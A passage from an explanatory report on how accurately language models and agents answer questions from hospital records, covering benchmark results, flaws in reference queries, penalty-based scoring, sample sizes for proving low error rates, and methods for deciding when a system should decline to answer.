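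More detailed prompts can reduce this kind of error. Adding checked diagnosis codes and the expected output columns to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's result score from 75.6 to 85.9 on questions of medium difficulty and from 69.8 to 77.0 on hard ones. A hospital could prepare the same information for its own common questions.

### Scores for agents that use FHIR

Research on FHIR agents covers newer models but tests different skills. MedAgentBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, consists mostly of single steps, such as retrieving one lab value or placing one order on a simulated server. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, cite a success rate of 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that often failed because it broke strict answer-format rules. They also raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model small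 enough for a hospital to run itself, by 22.67 percentage points. Instead of retraining the model, they gave it written rules drawn from its practice runs on the simulator.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 324 conversations based on MIMIC-IV records. In each conversation a doctor makes four requests, and the model can query the record over FHIR or question a simulated patient. Another model marked the answers against a checklist and agreed with human markers on 95% of the points in a sample. The models averaged 82.6 out of 100 on requests for one fact from the record and 47.5 on requests that needed two or more sources.

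Part of that drop comes from the simulated patients, not the records. Every model scored much lower when it had to interview the patient, so 47.5 probably understates how well a system that only reads the record would score. Scores also fell by an average of 5.3 points when the doctor wrote something like "given all this" instead of restating the earlier context.

All the models performed inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.7 did best over whole conversations, but it scored at least 60% on all four requests in only 23.5% of English conversations, and at least 75% in only 8.0%. Results also varied by language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.1 in English and 68.0 in Chinese, partly because in English it sometimes skipped calls to the record that it made correctly in Chinese. Du and colleagues suspect this happens because English training data contains more disclaimers saying that AI has no access to medical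 records.

PhysicianBench is the hardest of these tests. Its 100 consultation tasks require judgement and action as well as retrieval, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues ran each model three times.

| Model | Release | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 31.7% | 18.0% |
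| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 18.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored almost 19 points higher than a model released a month earlier, and companies have released newer models since, so agents can now score at least 46.3%. But newer versions do not always score higher, as the two Claude models show.

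The 46.3% also doesn't measure how often an agent finds the right fact. About half of all failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and only 12% concerned retrieval. The 12% understates the problem of wrong facts, because a model can retrieve the data and still misreport it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a stomach-acid drug, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 tended to report the literal data and made more calls to the record (an average of 42 per task, against 25 for Claude Opus 4.6).

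### Scores for models that read the chart

The best-documented accuracy on real hospital records comes from a system that reads each patient's whole record instead of writing SQL. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* covers 183 patients from one Finnish hospital region who had been screened, examined or treated for breast cancer. A model answered up to 21 fixed questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with 95.3% of its 1,664 answers correct.

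An oncologist reviewed the 78 of those answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong, and judged that 15 were correct, 15 had errors of no clinical importance, and 48 had clinically significant errors. This raises the accuracy slightly above the headline figure, to 96.2%, but about three in four of the confirmed errors were clinically significant. Those 48 answers are 2.9% of the total. The oncologist did not review the answers that the grader accepted, so this rate excludes any errors the grader missed.

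Rewording a question could also change whether the answer was correct. The researchers asked every question in two forms with the same meaning, and in 16 cases one form produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. A doctor who asks a question only once has no way of knowing whether their wording produced the correct answer or the error.

Several features of the study made the task easier than it would be in daily use. The prompt listed the allowed answers, and the records contained only material relevant to breast cancer. One oncologist labelled every question twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of questions on which the two labels differed. Those were probably the hardest questions, since even a specialist had answered them inconsistently. Among the remaining questions, models had the most trouble with the order of events. Accuracy on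 whether a patient had drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* tested only open models from 2024 and 2025 that fit in the 160 GB of graphics memory on the hospital's own hardware. Stronger commercial models might make fewer errors, but the study didn't test them. Engineers often save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, which can lower its score. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4-bit precision and to 65.1% at 8-bit precision, even though 8-bit keeps more detail. A hospital that runs its own model therefore has to test the exact version it installs, because a score published for another version may not apply.

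### Errors in the benchmarks

Reference queries need checking too. One of the sample questions that Lee, Chay and Choi give for SCARE is "Count the ICU visits of patient 10007058 since 2100." The reference query counts only visits that began in 2100. Read literally, the question also covers later years, so the query is wrong.

The end date is probably there because SCARE treats the end of 2100 as the present. Its queries for "this year" use the same date. The end date is harmless if the database holds nothing later. Another reference query, for a test given "since 12/2100", has no end date, which probably makes no difference within the benchmark either. On a live database, however, a query with a fixed end date would miss every visit after that date, and a benchmark whose data stops there could not reveal the mistake.

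Audits of general benchmarks have found many clear errors. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to flag suspect items and had SQL experts decide each case. Counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, they found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). In a BIRD database on thrombosis, for example, the reference queries calculate patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which adds a year to the age of anyone whose birthday is still to come that year.

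Other audits of BIRD give different totals, depending on what counts as an error. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 questions in BIRD's development set, about 27% of the 1,534. In the largest group of these, only the SQL was wrong. *SALUS* (2026) lists 134 wrong reference queries in a BIRD test set built for finding such errors. For one of these, the question asks for all accounts that meet a condition, but the reference query returns only one, so a model that found them all would be marked wrong.

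Annotation errors change both the scores and the ranking of the models. Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems. Twelve improved, and one of them, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. In five of the questions where CHESS had wrongly lost a point, the human annotators had left out DISTINCT. Four systems got worse, in some cases because they had been credited for making the same mistake as the annotators.

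These error rates do not apply to the clinical benchmarks, which have different authors and methods. But EHRSQL's reference queries come from templates, so a wrong query in one template is repeated for every question made from it. A model trained on those questions learns the mistake and is marked correct for repeating it.

The databases used in a test limit what it can detect. SCARE uses the small demonstration editions of MIMIC-IV and eICU, which makes it more likely that a wrong query will return the right answer by chance. Its schemas are also small. The databases in Spider 2.0-Snow, which imitate those of large companies, average 812 columns, about seven times as many as SCARE's largest database. Lee, Chay and Choi acknowledge that many production systems are larger than SCARE's databases and leave open how well the results would carry over.

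To protect patients, Lee, Hwang and colleagues de-identified the data in EHRSQL by shuffling values at random across all patients, so a person's drugs may not match their diagnoses. A system that checks whether its answers make clinical sense, for example by questioning insulin in a patient without diabetes, would gain nothing from that check on this data.

### What the scores mean for one hospital

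None of these scores predicts the error rate on a particular hospital's database. The true rate could be lower, because newer models are stronger and some of the "errors" are faults in the reference queries. It could also be higher, because live records are larger and less tidy than the test databases. The ranking of the models is no more reliable, since it changed considerably when Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions.

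The mix of questions alone can shift a result by 20 points. Du and colleagues measured averages of 82.6 for single facts and 47.5 for requests that need several sources. A system that matched those averages would average 75.6 on a ward where 80% of requests are for single facts, and 54.5 on a ward where 20% are.

The studies agree that models do well when the record states the answer in one place and worse when they must combine sources, follow the order of treatments or define a group of patients. This holds for SQL, FHIR agents and whole-chart reading, so a hospital can expect the same pattern, even though it cannot assume the same accuracy percentages.

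To measure accuracy for itself, a hospital has to test the installed system on questions its staff have actually asked, against its own schema, with reference answers checked by someone who knows the data. The test patients should include one with two stays, one with a cancelled lab result and one whose drug appears only under a brand name, because a wrong query can still return the right answer for a patient with none of these.

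## How low must the error rate be?

A hospital can measure a system's error rate by testing it on the hospital's own questions. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does, which execution accuracy does not take into account.

### The Reliability Score

The Reliability Score comes from Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, a test of text-to-SQL systems that may decline to answer. Each question earns or loses points:

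| Question | What the system does | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answers correctly | +1 | Returns 4.1 as Anna Berg's latest potassium |
| Answerable | Refuses | 0 | Returns no value |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly | minus the penalty | Returns 3.4, the morning's value |
| Unanswerable | Refuses | +1 | Declines to say who is driving Anna home, which no table records |
| Unanswerable | Answers | minus the penalty | Returns the name of her emergency contact |

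The score is the average over all questions, and papers often multiply it by 100. The penalty is the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit from a right one. TrustSQL uses penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of questions in the test. At a penalty of N, a single mistake outweighs all the correct answers combined.

The penalty applies only to wrong answers that a system delivers, so its error rate can be calculated from its scores at two penalties. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning system scored 88.17 at penalty 0 and 81.32 at penalty 10. Dividing the 6.85-point difference by 10 gives an error rate of 0.685%, or 8 wrong answers on the 1,167 test questions. At penalty N, where N is the number of test questions, those 8 answers lowered the score to −711.83.

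A system that refuses every question would have scored 20 in that competition at any penalty, because a fifth of the questions were unanswerable. The same system scores 50 in TrustSQL and 3 on the questions that Song and colleagues used, so scores from different tests are not comparable. It is still a good baseline within one test. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, all 14 systems beat it at penalty 0 and none did at penalty 10. Three of them tied at 85.3 at penalty 0. At penalty 10, the two that answered about 5% of the questions wrongly fell to 36.1 and 36.6, and the one that answered about 13% wrongly fell to −48.0.

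### When a system should answer

Suppose a system has an answer ready, and the answer has probability *p* of being right. Delivering it earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses the penalty, *c*, with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is:

```
p − c × (1 − p)
```

Refusing an answerable question earns 0, so the system should deliver the answer when this expression is at least 0. Rearranged, the condition is:

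```
p ≥ c / (1 + c)
```

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.8 when it is 4 and 0.9 when it is 9. Song and colleagues use these three penalties and credit the rule to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of guessing. They also raise the threshold slightly if the question might be unanswerable, because a refusal might then earn a point. At a penalty of 9, a 5% chance that the question is unanswerable raises the threshold from 0.900 to 0.905.

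The rule only works if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a system attaches 95% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the expected score per answer appears to be 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.50 points, but it is actually 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.50. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

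Now take a system that answers 1,000 answerable questions, 950 correctly and 50 wrongly. Suppose also that it can tell which 200 questions are hard. It gets 79% of those right and 99% of the other 800, which together make 950. The table compares answering everything with refusing the 200 hard questions:

| Penalty | Score if it answers all 1,000 | Score if it refuses the 200 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
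| 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 99 | −4.0 | 0 |

At a penalty of 19, one wrong answer cancels out 19 correct ones, so a system with 95% accuracy is no better than no system. The same model becomes useful again if it refuses the hard questions, but it then leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered. At a penalty of 99, even answers that are 99% reliable are no better than no system.

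### Who sets the penalty?

The published penalties are round numbers that represent lenient and strict conditions. The EHRSQL competition organisers call a penalty of 10 moderately rigorous. A hospital can't treat any of these penalties as an estimate of harm to its own patients.

The choice of penalty shouldn't be left to the developer, whose product looks better when the penalty is low. Clinicians' interests are mixed, because they save time while the patient bears most of the harm. In England, both the manufacturers of health software and the organisations that use it have a duty to assess the risk. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a separate standard for each. Both versions date from 2018. A consultation on improving them was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

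A hospital can set a threshold by asking people who know the consequences how many correct lookups they would give up to avoid one particular mistake. A bed manager might give up 3 to avoid a wrong discharge date, so an answer about discharge dates must be at least 75% likely to be correct. A pharmacist might give up 1,000 to avoid a missed penicillin allergy, which raises the threshold to 99.9%. These answers are rough, but they make the hospital state a judgement that would otherwise go unnoticed in a software setting.

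### Weighting errors by harm

The bed manager and the pharmacist also show what is wrong with a single penalty, which treats a wrong discharge date like a missed allergy. The alternative is to weight each error by the harm it could do. The NHS has a five-level scale for the harm that health software could cause. The safety report for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from its urgent-care phone line, uses it. In shortened form:

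| Level | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term | Minor injury without recovery expected in the short term |
| Significant | Minor injury without recovery expected in the short term | Minor injury with recovery expected in the short term, or inconvenience |
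| Minor | Minor injury with recovery expected in the short term, or inconvenience | |

A missed allergy that kills one patient is Major, and a wrong discharge date is usually Minor. The scale also depends on how many patients are affected, so a wrong group count that leads a hospital to choose a worse treatment could rank as high as a single death.

The scale has no numbers, so a hospital has to add its own weights. For example, two hypothetical systems each answer 1,000 questions. System A makes 50 errors, all wrong discharge dates. System B makes 10 errors, 8 wrong discharge dates and 2 missed allergies. With a penalty of 9 points for every error, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.90. If the penalty is 2 points for a wrong date and 1,000 for a missed allergy, A scores 0.85 and B scores −1.03. The 1,000 is a guess, but A scores higher whenever the penalty for a missed allergy is above 62.

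The direction of an error matters too, since missing a penicillin allergy is far more dangerous than wrongly reporting one. A system should need much more certainty to answer "no allergy recorded" than to show an allergy entry.

Evaluations of medical language models have seldom assessed harm in this way. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of studies in which models summarize clinical text, found that only 20% of the studies analysed failures and that there was no standard framework for assessing the risk. Some newer tests measure safety and usefulness separately. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* tests models on 2,069 clinical scenarios, using 30 criteria that clinical experts tied to particular risks and benefits.

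### When accuracy and safety diverge

Dangerous errors can become more common while accuracy improves. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions on radiology. A radiologist had marked each wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. If the model also kept choosing a risky wrong option when asked repeatedly, the researchers called this dangerous overconfidence. Each model answered under six conditions:

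| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| An explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
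| The same explanation with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Replacing the single search with the multi-step one raised accuracy by 2.1 points but raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. High-risk errors rose only slightly, by about one and a half questions per model. The study's title is a little too strong, because the clinician's explanation improved both accuracy and safety in all 34 models. The questions involved no patient records, so these percentages do not apply to record queries. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to count dangerous errors separately whenever they change how a system fetches its data.

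Two-thirds of the high-risk errors that models made from the question alone were dangerously overconfident. This is also a problem for the delivery rule, because a filter based on how consistently a model repeats its answer would have let those errors through.

### How small rates add up

If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a doctor who asks 20 questions in a day has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95^20). At an error rate of 1% the chance is 18%. At 0.1% it is 2%, but a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day would still get one wrong answer a day on average.

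Real errors are not fully independent. If a system misreads one kind of question, a doctor who asks that question about every patient on a ward gets a wrong answer each time, while someone who asks varied questions sees scattered errors. The average number of errors is the same, but the repeated ones may be more dangerous because consistent answers across a ward look reassuring.

### What a test can prove

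A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 independent answers with no error give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, when no errors occur, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited this formula to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

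Combined with the delivery rule, the formula tells a hospital how much testing a given penalty demands:

| Penalty | Highest tolerable error rate | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 60 |
| 99 | 1% | 300 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

These are minimums. If a test has one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of answers tested, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 475 answers.

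The trials must also be independent, but benchmark questions often aren't. The 934 answerable test questions in the EHRSQL 2024 competition come from 134 templates. If a system handles all questions from one template the same way, a perfect result is closer to 134 trials than 934, and it supports an error rate below 2.2%, not 0.3%. After fixing the mistakes found in a test, developers need new questions to measure the corrected system's error rate, because the old ones can no longer reveal its other mistakes.

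A large random test can still miss a rare and severe error. Suppose 1 question in 100 concerns allergies, and for 1 in 20 of those questions the record lists the allergy only under an unusual name that the system always misses. The system then fails in this way on 1 question in 2,000. A random test of 300 questions has an 86% chance of containing no such case, and a test of 3,000 still has a 22% chance.

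A targeted test finds the fault immediately, because the testers choose patients with unusual allergy entries. It also needs far fewer questions when the system does well. If 60 such patients produce no errors, the failure rate in these cases is below 5%, and since they make up 1 question in 2,000, this kind of error affects fewer than 1 in 40,000 questions overall. A random test would need 120,000 error-free answers to show that. But a targeted test covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and the calculation depends on a good estimate of how common they are.

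*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that people who monitor drug safety apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as one age group, as well as to whole trials. Likewise, a hospital that finds no errors in 3,000 answers, 60 of them about allergies, has shown an error rate below 0.1% overall but only below 5% for allergies.

Wind and colleagues found that severe errors cluster in a small share of questions. On each of the 15 most dangerous of the 200 questions, 18 to 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer when given only the question. These 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for at least a third of the high-risk errors. If a hospital's questions contain a similar cluster, most of the testing effort should go there.

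### How often people get it wrong

People who read charts also make mistakes. The best evidence comes from medical research, where trained staff copy facts from patient records into study databases. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published from 1978 to 2008 and found an average error rate of 6.57% for this work, with individual rates from 0.7% to almost 28%. Typing data from a form into a computer produced errors in only 0.29% of fields, so most of the errors come from finding and interpreting the facts in the record.

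Training and regular checks lower the error rate. For a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal, the same research group had a second person independently repeat the work on 215 cases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* that the first reader was wrong in 1.24% of all fields and 3.04% of the fields that contained data. The rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks.

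The human error rate of 3.04% is close to the 2.9% of answers in which Llama-3.1-70B made clinically significant errors on Finnish cancer records. The comparison is loose, since the human figure includes trivial mistakes and the Finnish researchers dropped the questions on which their own oncologist was inconsistent. Research staff filling in a form may also do better or worse than a busy doctor looking for one value. Still, the human figures suggest that a system with a 1% error rate could match careful people on simple facts, and that testers need better reference answers than one person reading a chart can supply. In the newborn study, the two readers disagreed on 2,394 fields, and the records had to be checked again to show that the first reader was wrong in 573 of them.

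The human error rate also affects how a refusal should be scored. The Reliability Score gives a refusal 0 points, as if the doctor then went without the fact, but the doctor usually looks it up in the chart. If the doctor would find the right value 97% of the time, a system that is right 98% of the time does less harm by answering than by refusing, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. A system that is right 95% of the time passes the threshold for a penalty of 9, yet makes more errors than the doctor would. The doctor's own accuracy may therefore be the more demanding standard for dangerous questions. At a penalty of 99, one extra percentage point of error cancels the whole benefit of a right answer, and saving the doctor a few minutes is unlikely to make up for that.

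For questions about groups of patients, it's hard even to say what the human error rate is. In *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023), nine expert teams tried to select the same group of diabetes patients from a published study's description. The organisers, working with the study's original author, had built a reference group of 6,196 people. The teams' groups ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 people. The median overlap between a team's group and the reference group was 9.4%, and one team's group shared no patients with it.

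The task was fair in most respects. Ostropolets and colleagues gave the 54 participants the correct diagnosis and drug codes, and each team had an expert in the software and a clinician or epidemiologist, though they worked for one day and used insurance claims instead of hospital records. The differences arose because the teams turned sentences such as "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" into different combinations of visits, drugs and dates. A language model given the same sentence would have to make the same choices, and an error rate for its answer means little until the people asking agree on the definition.

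## Can the system recognise questions it should not answer?

Current systems can recognise only some of the questions they should not answer. Language models now refuse most questions about data that the record does not hold, but they often fail to detect that a question has two meanings. The filters that stop wrong answers also stop many right ones. A confidence threshold protects patients only if the system can distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones.

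### Three reasons not to answer

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a test in which systems can ask the user questions, defines a question as unanswerable if no query on the database would answer it. It defines a question as ambiguous if two or more queries that can return different results would each answer a reasonable reading of it. In a third case, the question is clear and the data exist, but the model's query may be wrong.

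| Question | Problem | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this patient's blood type?" | Unanswerable if no table records it | "This database does not record blood types." |
| "Predict this patient's outcome" | Unanswerable, because SQL only retrieves and summarizes data | "I can only look up what is recorded." |
| "Sodium?" | Ambiguous: the latest value, the trend, or the amount in a drip | The latest value with its time, and an offer of the trend |
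| "Recent high blood pressure cases" | Ambiguous: how recent, how high, and whether to count patients or readings | "Since when, and above what value?" |
| "Is Paul Stone allergic to penicillin?" | Answerable, but the query is doubtful | "I could not look this up reliably," with a link to the allergy list |

The first four rows adapt examples that Lee, Chay and Choi collected for SCARE, and the last is invented.

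The wording of a refusal matters for safety. Suppose a system cannot write a reliable query about Paul Stone's allergies and responds that the record has no such information. That statement is false, and a doctor may conclude from it that he has no allergy. The Reliability Score does not capture this error because it does not depend on how a refusal is worded.

The system can resolve some ambiguous questions without asking the user to clarify. Sullutrone and colleagues count questions containing "my" as ambiguous, because the right query depends on who is asking. On a ward, the system can use the login to work out who "my patients" are.

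### The EHRSQL 2024 competition

Lee, Kweon and colleagues, who organised the EHRSQL 2024 shared task, report that more than 100 people applied and eight teams finished. The questions concerned the 100 patients in the demonstration edition of MIMIC-IV. Unanswerable questions made up 450 of the 5,124 training questions (9%) and 233 of the 1,167 test questions (20%). The test set also included answerable questions from 34 templates absent from the training data.

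The organisers made the unanswerable questions harder than those in the original EHRSQL, because earlier research had shown that simple wording statistics could filter out most of the old ones. The new ones ask for columns that do not exist or for things that SQL cannot do. They appeared only in the development and test sets, so the teams could not train on labelled examples of them.

The organisers ranked the teams by Reliability Score at a penalty of 10. The last two columns below follow from the published scores. The drop in score between penalties of 0 and N (the number of test questions) gives the number of wrong answers, including answers to unanswerable questions. Questions that earned neither a point nor a penalty were answerable ones that the system refused.

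| Team | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Penalty N | Wrong answers | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.17 | 81.32 | −711.83 | 8 | 130 (14%) |
| PromptMind | 82.60 | 74.89 | −817.40 | 9 | 194 (21%) |
| ProbGate | 81.92 | 74.21 | −818.08 | 9 | 202 (22%) |
| KU-DMIS | 72.07 | 59.21 | −1,427.93 | 15 | 311 (33%) |
| AIRI NLP | 68.89 | 44.04 | −2,831.11 | 29 | 334 (36%) |
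| LTRC-IIITH | 66.84 | 43.70 | −2,633.16 | 27 | 360 (39%) |
| Saama Technologies | 53.21 | 36.08 | −1,946.79 | 20 | 526 (56%) |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.14 | −713.37 | −84,885.86 | 849 | 153 (16%) |
| Refusing everything | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 934 (100%) |

The winner also led at a penalty of 5, with a score of 84.75. At a penalty of N, no team came close to the score a system would get by refusing every question. Saama Technologies refused more than half of the answerable questions but still gave 20 wrong answers, more than twice as many as the winner.

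### How the teams decided when to refuse

Three teams used a separate classifier to judge whether the database could answer the question. *LTRC-IIITH at EHRSQL 2024* (Thomas, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, in which one module screens the question, another writes the SQL, and a final module rejects queries that fail to run or have low confidence scores. The three teams came fifth, sixth and seventh, but they wrote their SQL with smaller models than most of the leading teams used, so the ranking is poor evidence against classifiers.

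*ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2024) offers a fairer comparison because it tests several filters on the same SQL generator, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task. The reported scores imply that, on the 1,163 development questions, the system gave 90 wrong answers with a small T5 model as the classifier, 70 with GPT-3.5 as the classifier, and 11 with a threshold on token probabilities. A classifier that only sorts questions cannot detect a wrong query written for a clear, answerable question. The threshold catches some of those errors, but it refused 160 answerable questions, compared with 23 for the T5 classifier.

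As a model writes a query, it assigns a probability to each token. Kim and colleagues based their threshold on the average of the ten lowest log-probabilities in each query, excluding SQL keywords such as SELECT, which are easy to predict. They ranked all the queries by this average and refused the 425 lowest. Without any filter, their model correctly answered 858 of the 934 answerable test questions, but it also answered all 233 unanswerable ones and scored −191.25 at a penalty of 10. With the threshold and a filter for queries that fail to run, it gave only 9 wrong answers, but it also refused 202 answerable questions, at least 126 of which the unfiltered model had answered correctly.

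Kim and colleagues chose the number 425 using the test set. They knew that 19.97% of its questions were unanswerable because a system that refuses every question scores 19.97%. A hospital does not know this share for its own questions, and it cannot rank a whole day's questions before answering the first one. It would need a fixed cutoff based on questions from its own staff.

Two teams used agreement between outputs to decide when to answer. Gundabathula and Kolar (2024), in *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024*, combined several models. According to Lee, Kweon and colleagues, the system answered only when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus all agreed. KU-DMIS asked one model for several queries and refused if they were inconsistent. Checking for agreement catches random errors but works much less well for ambiguous questions, because models tend to pick the same reading. When at least five of the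 ten models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested leaned towards one reading of an ambiguous question, 94% of them leaned the same way.

The winners, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), first trained GPT-3.5 on the official data and ran it on the development and test questions (*LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*). They then added the questions it labelled unanswerable to the training data and trained again. This let the model learn from the wording of the test questions, which differed a lot from that of the training questions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues warn that the method may not transfer to live use, where future questions aren't available for training. A hospital could still retrain regularly on the questions its staff have already asked.

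Jo and colleagues refused to answer when the model was very unsure of even one token in its query, or when the query failed or returned nothing. Refusing on empty results suits a competition in which an empty result is probably a mistake, but on a live record the system would refuse every question whose correct answer is "none".

### Sentinel: reading the agent's transcript

The competition systems wrote a query and then accepted or refused it. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published Sentinel, a method for agents that work in several steps. It does not modify the agent, which writes its reasoning and an SQL query, receives the result, and repeats this until it commits to an answer or declines. As the transcript grows, one small classifier estimates the probability that the database can answer the question, and another estimates the probability that the agent's answer will be right.

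To train the classifiers, Song and colleagues ran each agent on 6,179 EHRSQL questions, cut every transcript off after each step, and labelled each piece with how the run had ended. They used another 2,160 questions to set the thresholds and correct overconfident estimates. Sentinel can then intervene at three points:

- Before the agent's first step, a gate reads the question alone and refuses it if the database is very unlikely to hold the answer. The researchers set the gate to refuse at most 0.5% of the answerable questions in the threshold-setting data. It keeps checking as the agent works.
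- During the run, Sentinel can stop the agent if a correct answer has become too unlikely.
- At the end, it withholds the answer unless its estimated probability of being right meets the delivery rule for the chosen penalty.

One question asked for a patient's prescriptions "in another department", although the database does not link prescriptions to departments. The agent searched for seven steps before it declined. From the wording alone, the classifier had estimated a less than one in a thousand chance that the question was answerable, so the gate would have refused it before the first step.

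The final test used 2,101 questions from MIMIC-III, of which 60 were unanswerable, and none shared a template with the training questions. The published headline figures are for GPT-4o alone, not averages over the five agents. With Sentinel at a penalty of 1, the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%, and coverage fell from 84% to 55%. Per 100 questions, Sentinel therefore cut wrong answers from about 39 to 17 and right answers from about 45 to 38. Almost a third of the delivered answers were still wrong.

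In the table, the scores are averages per question, so 0.24 corresponds to 24 on the competition's scale.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Penalty 1, alone | Penalty 1, with Sentinel | Penalty 9, alone | Penalty 9, with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | +0.08 | +0.24 | −3.02 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.02 | +0.21 | −3.53 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | −0.23 | +0.06 | −3.91 | +0.03 |
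| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | −0.46 | +0.10 | −5.72 | +0.03 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.7% | −0.46 | +0.04 | −4.64 | +0.03 |
| None (refusing everything) | | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

At a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, Sentinel refuses almost every question. Its estimated probability that GPT-4o was correct passed the required 0.9 on only three questions, and the resulting score of +0.03 is no better than refusing everything. Refusing is the right decision for agents this weak, but it leaves the clinician without an answer, and a penalty of 9 is low for a question about allergies.

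The accuracy figures also depend on how Song and colleagues marked the answers. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed every answer that did not exactly match the reference, and it changed the mark from wrong to right for about a quarter of all answers. Some of these changes were surely correct, since exact matching rejects right answers in a different format. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with each other on 93. The judge matched them on 69 of those 93, with errors in both directions. Under exact matching, only 52% of the answers GPT-4o delivered at a penalty of 1 were right, and Sentinel's advantage over refusing everything fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

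It is hard to judge from this test how well the gate recognises unanswerable questions, because most of those in the data were short phrases from about 16 templates. A simple method based on word counts separated them from the answerable questions almost as well as the classifiers did. Clinicians' unanswerable questions will often look like ordinary questions.

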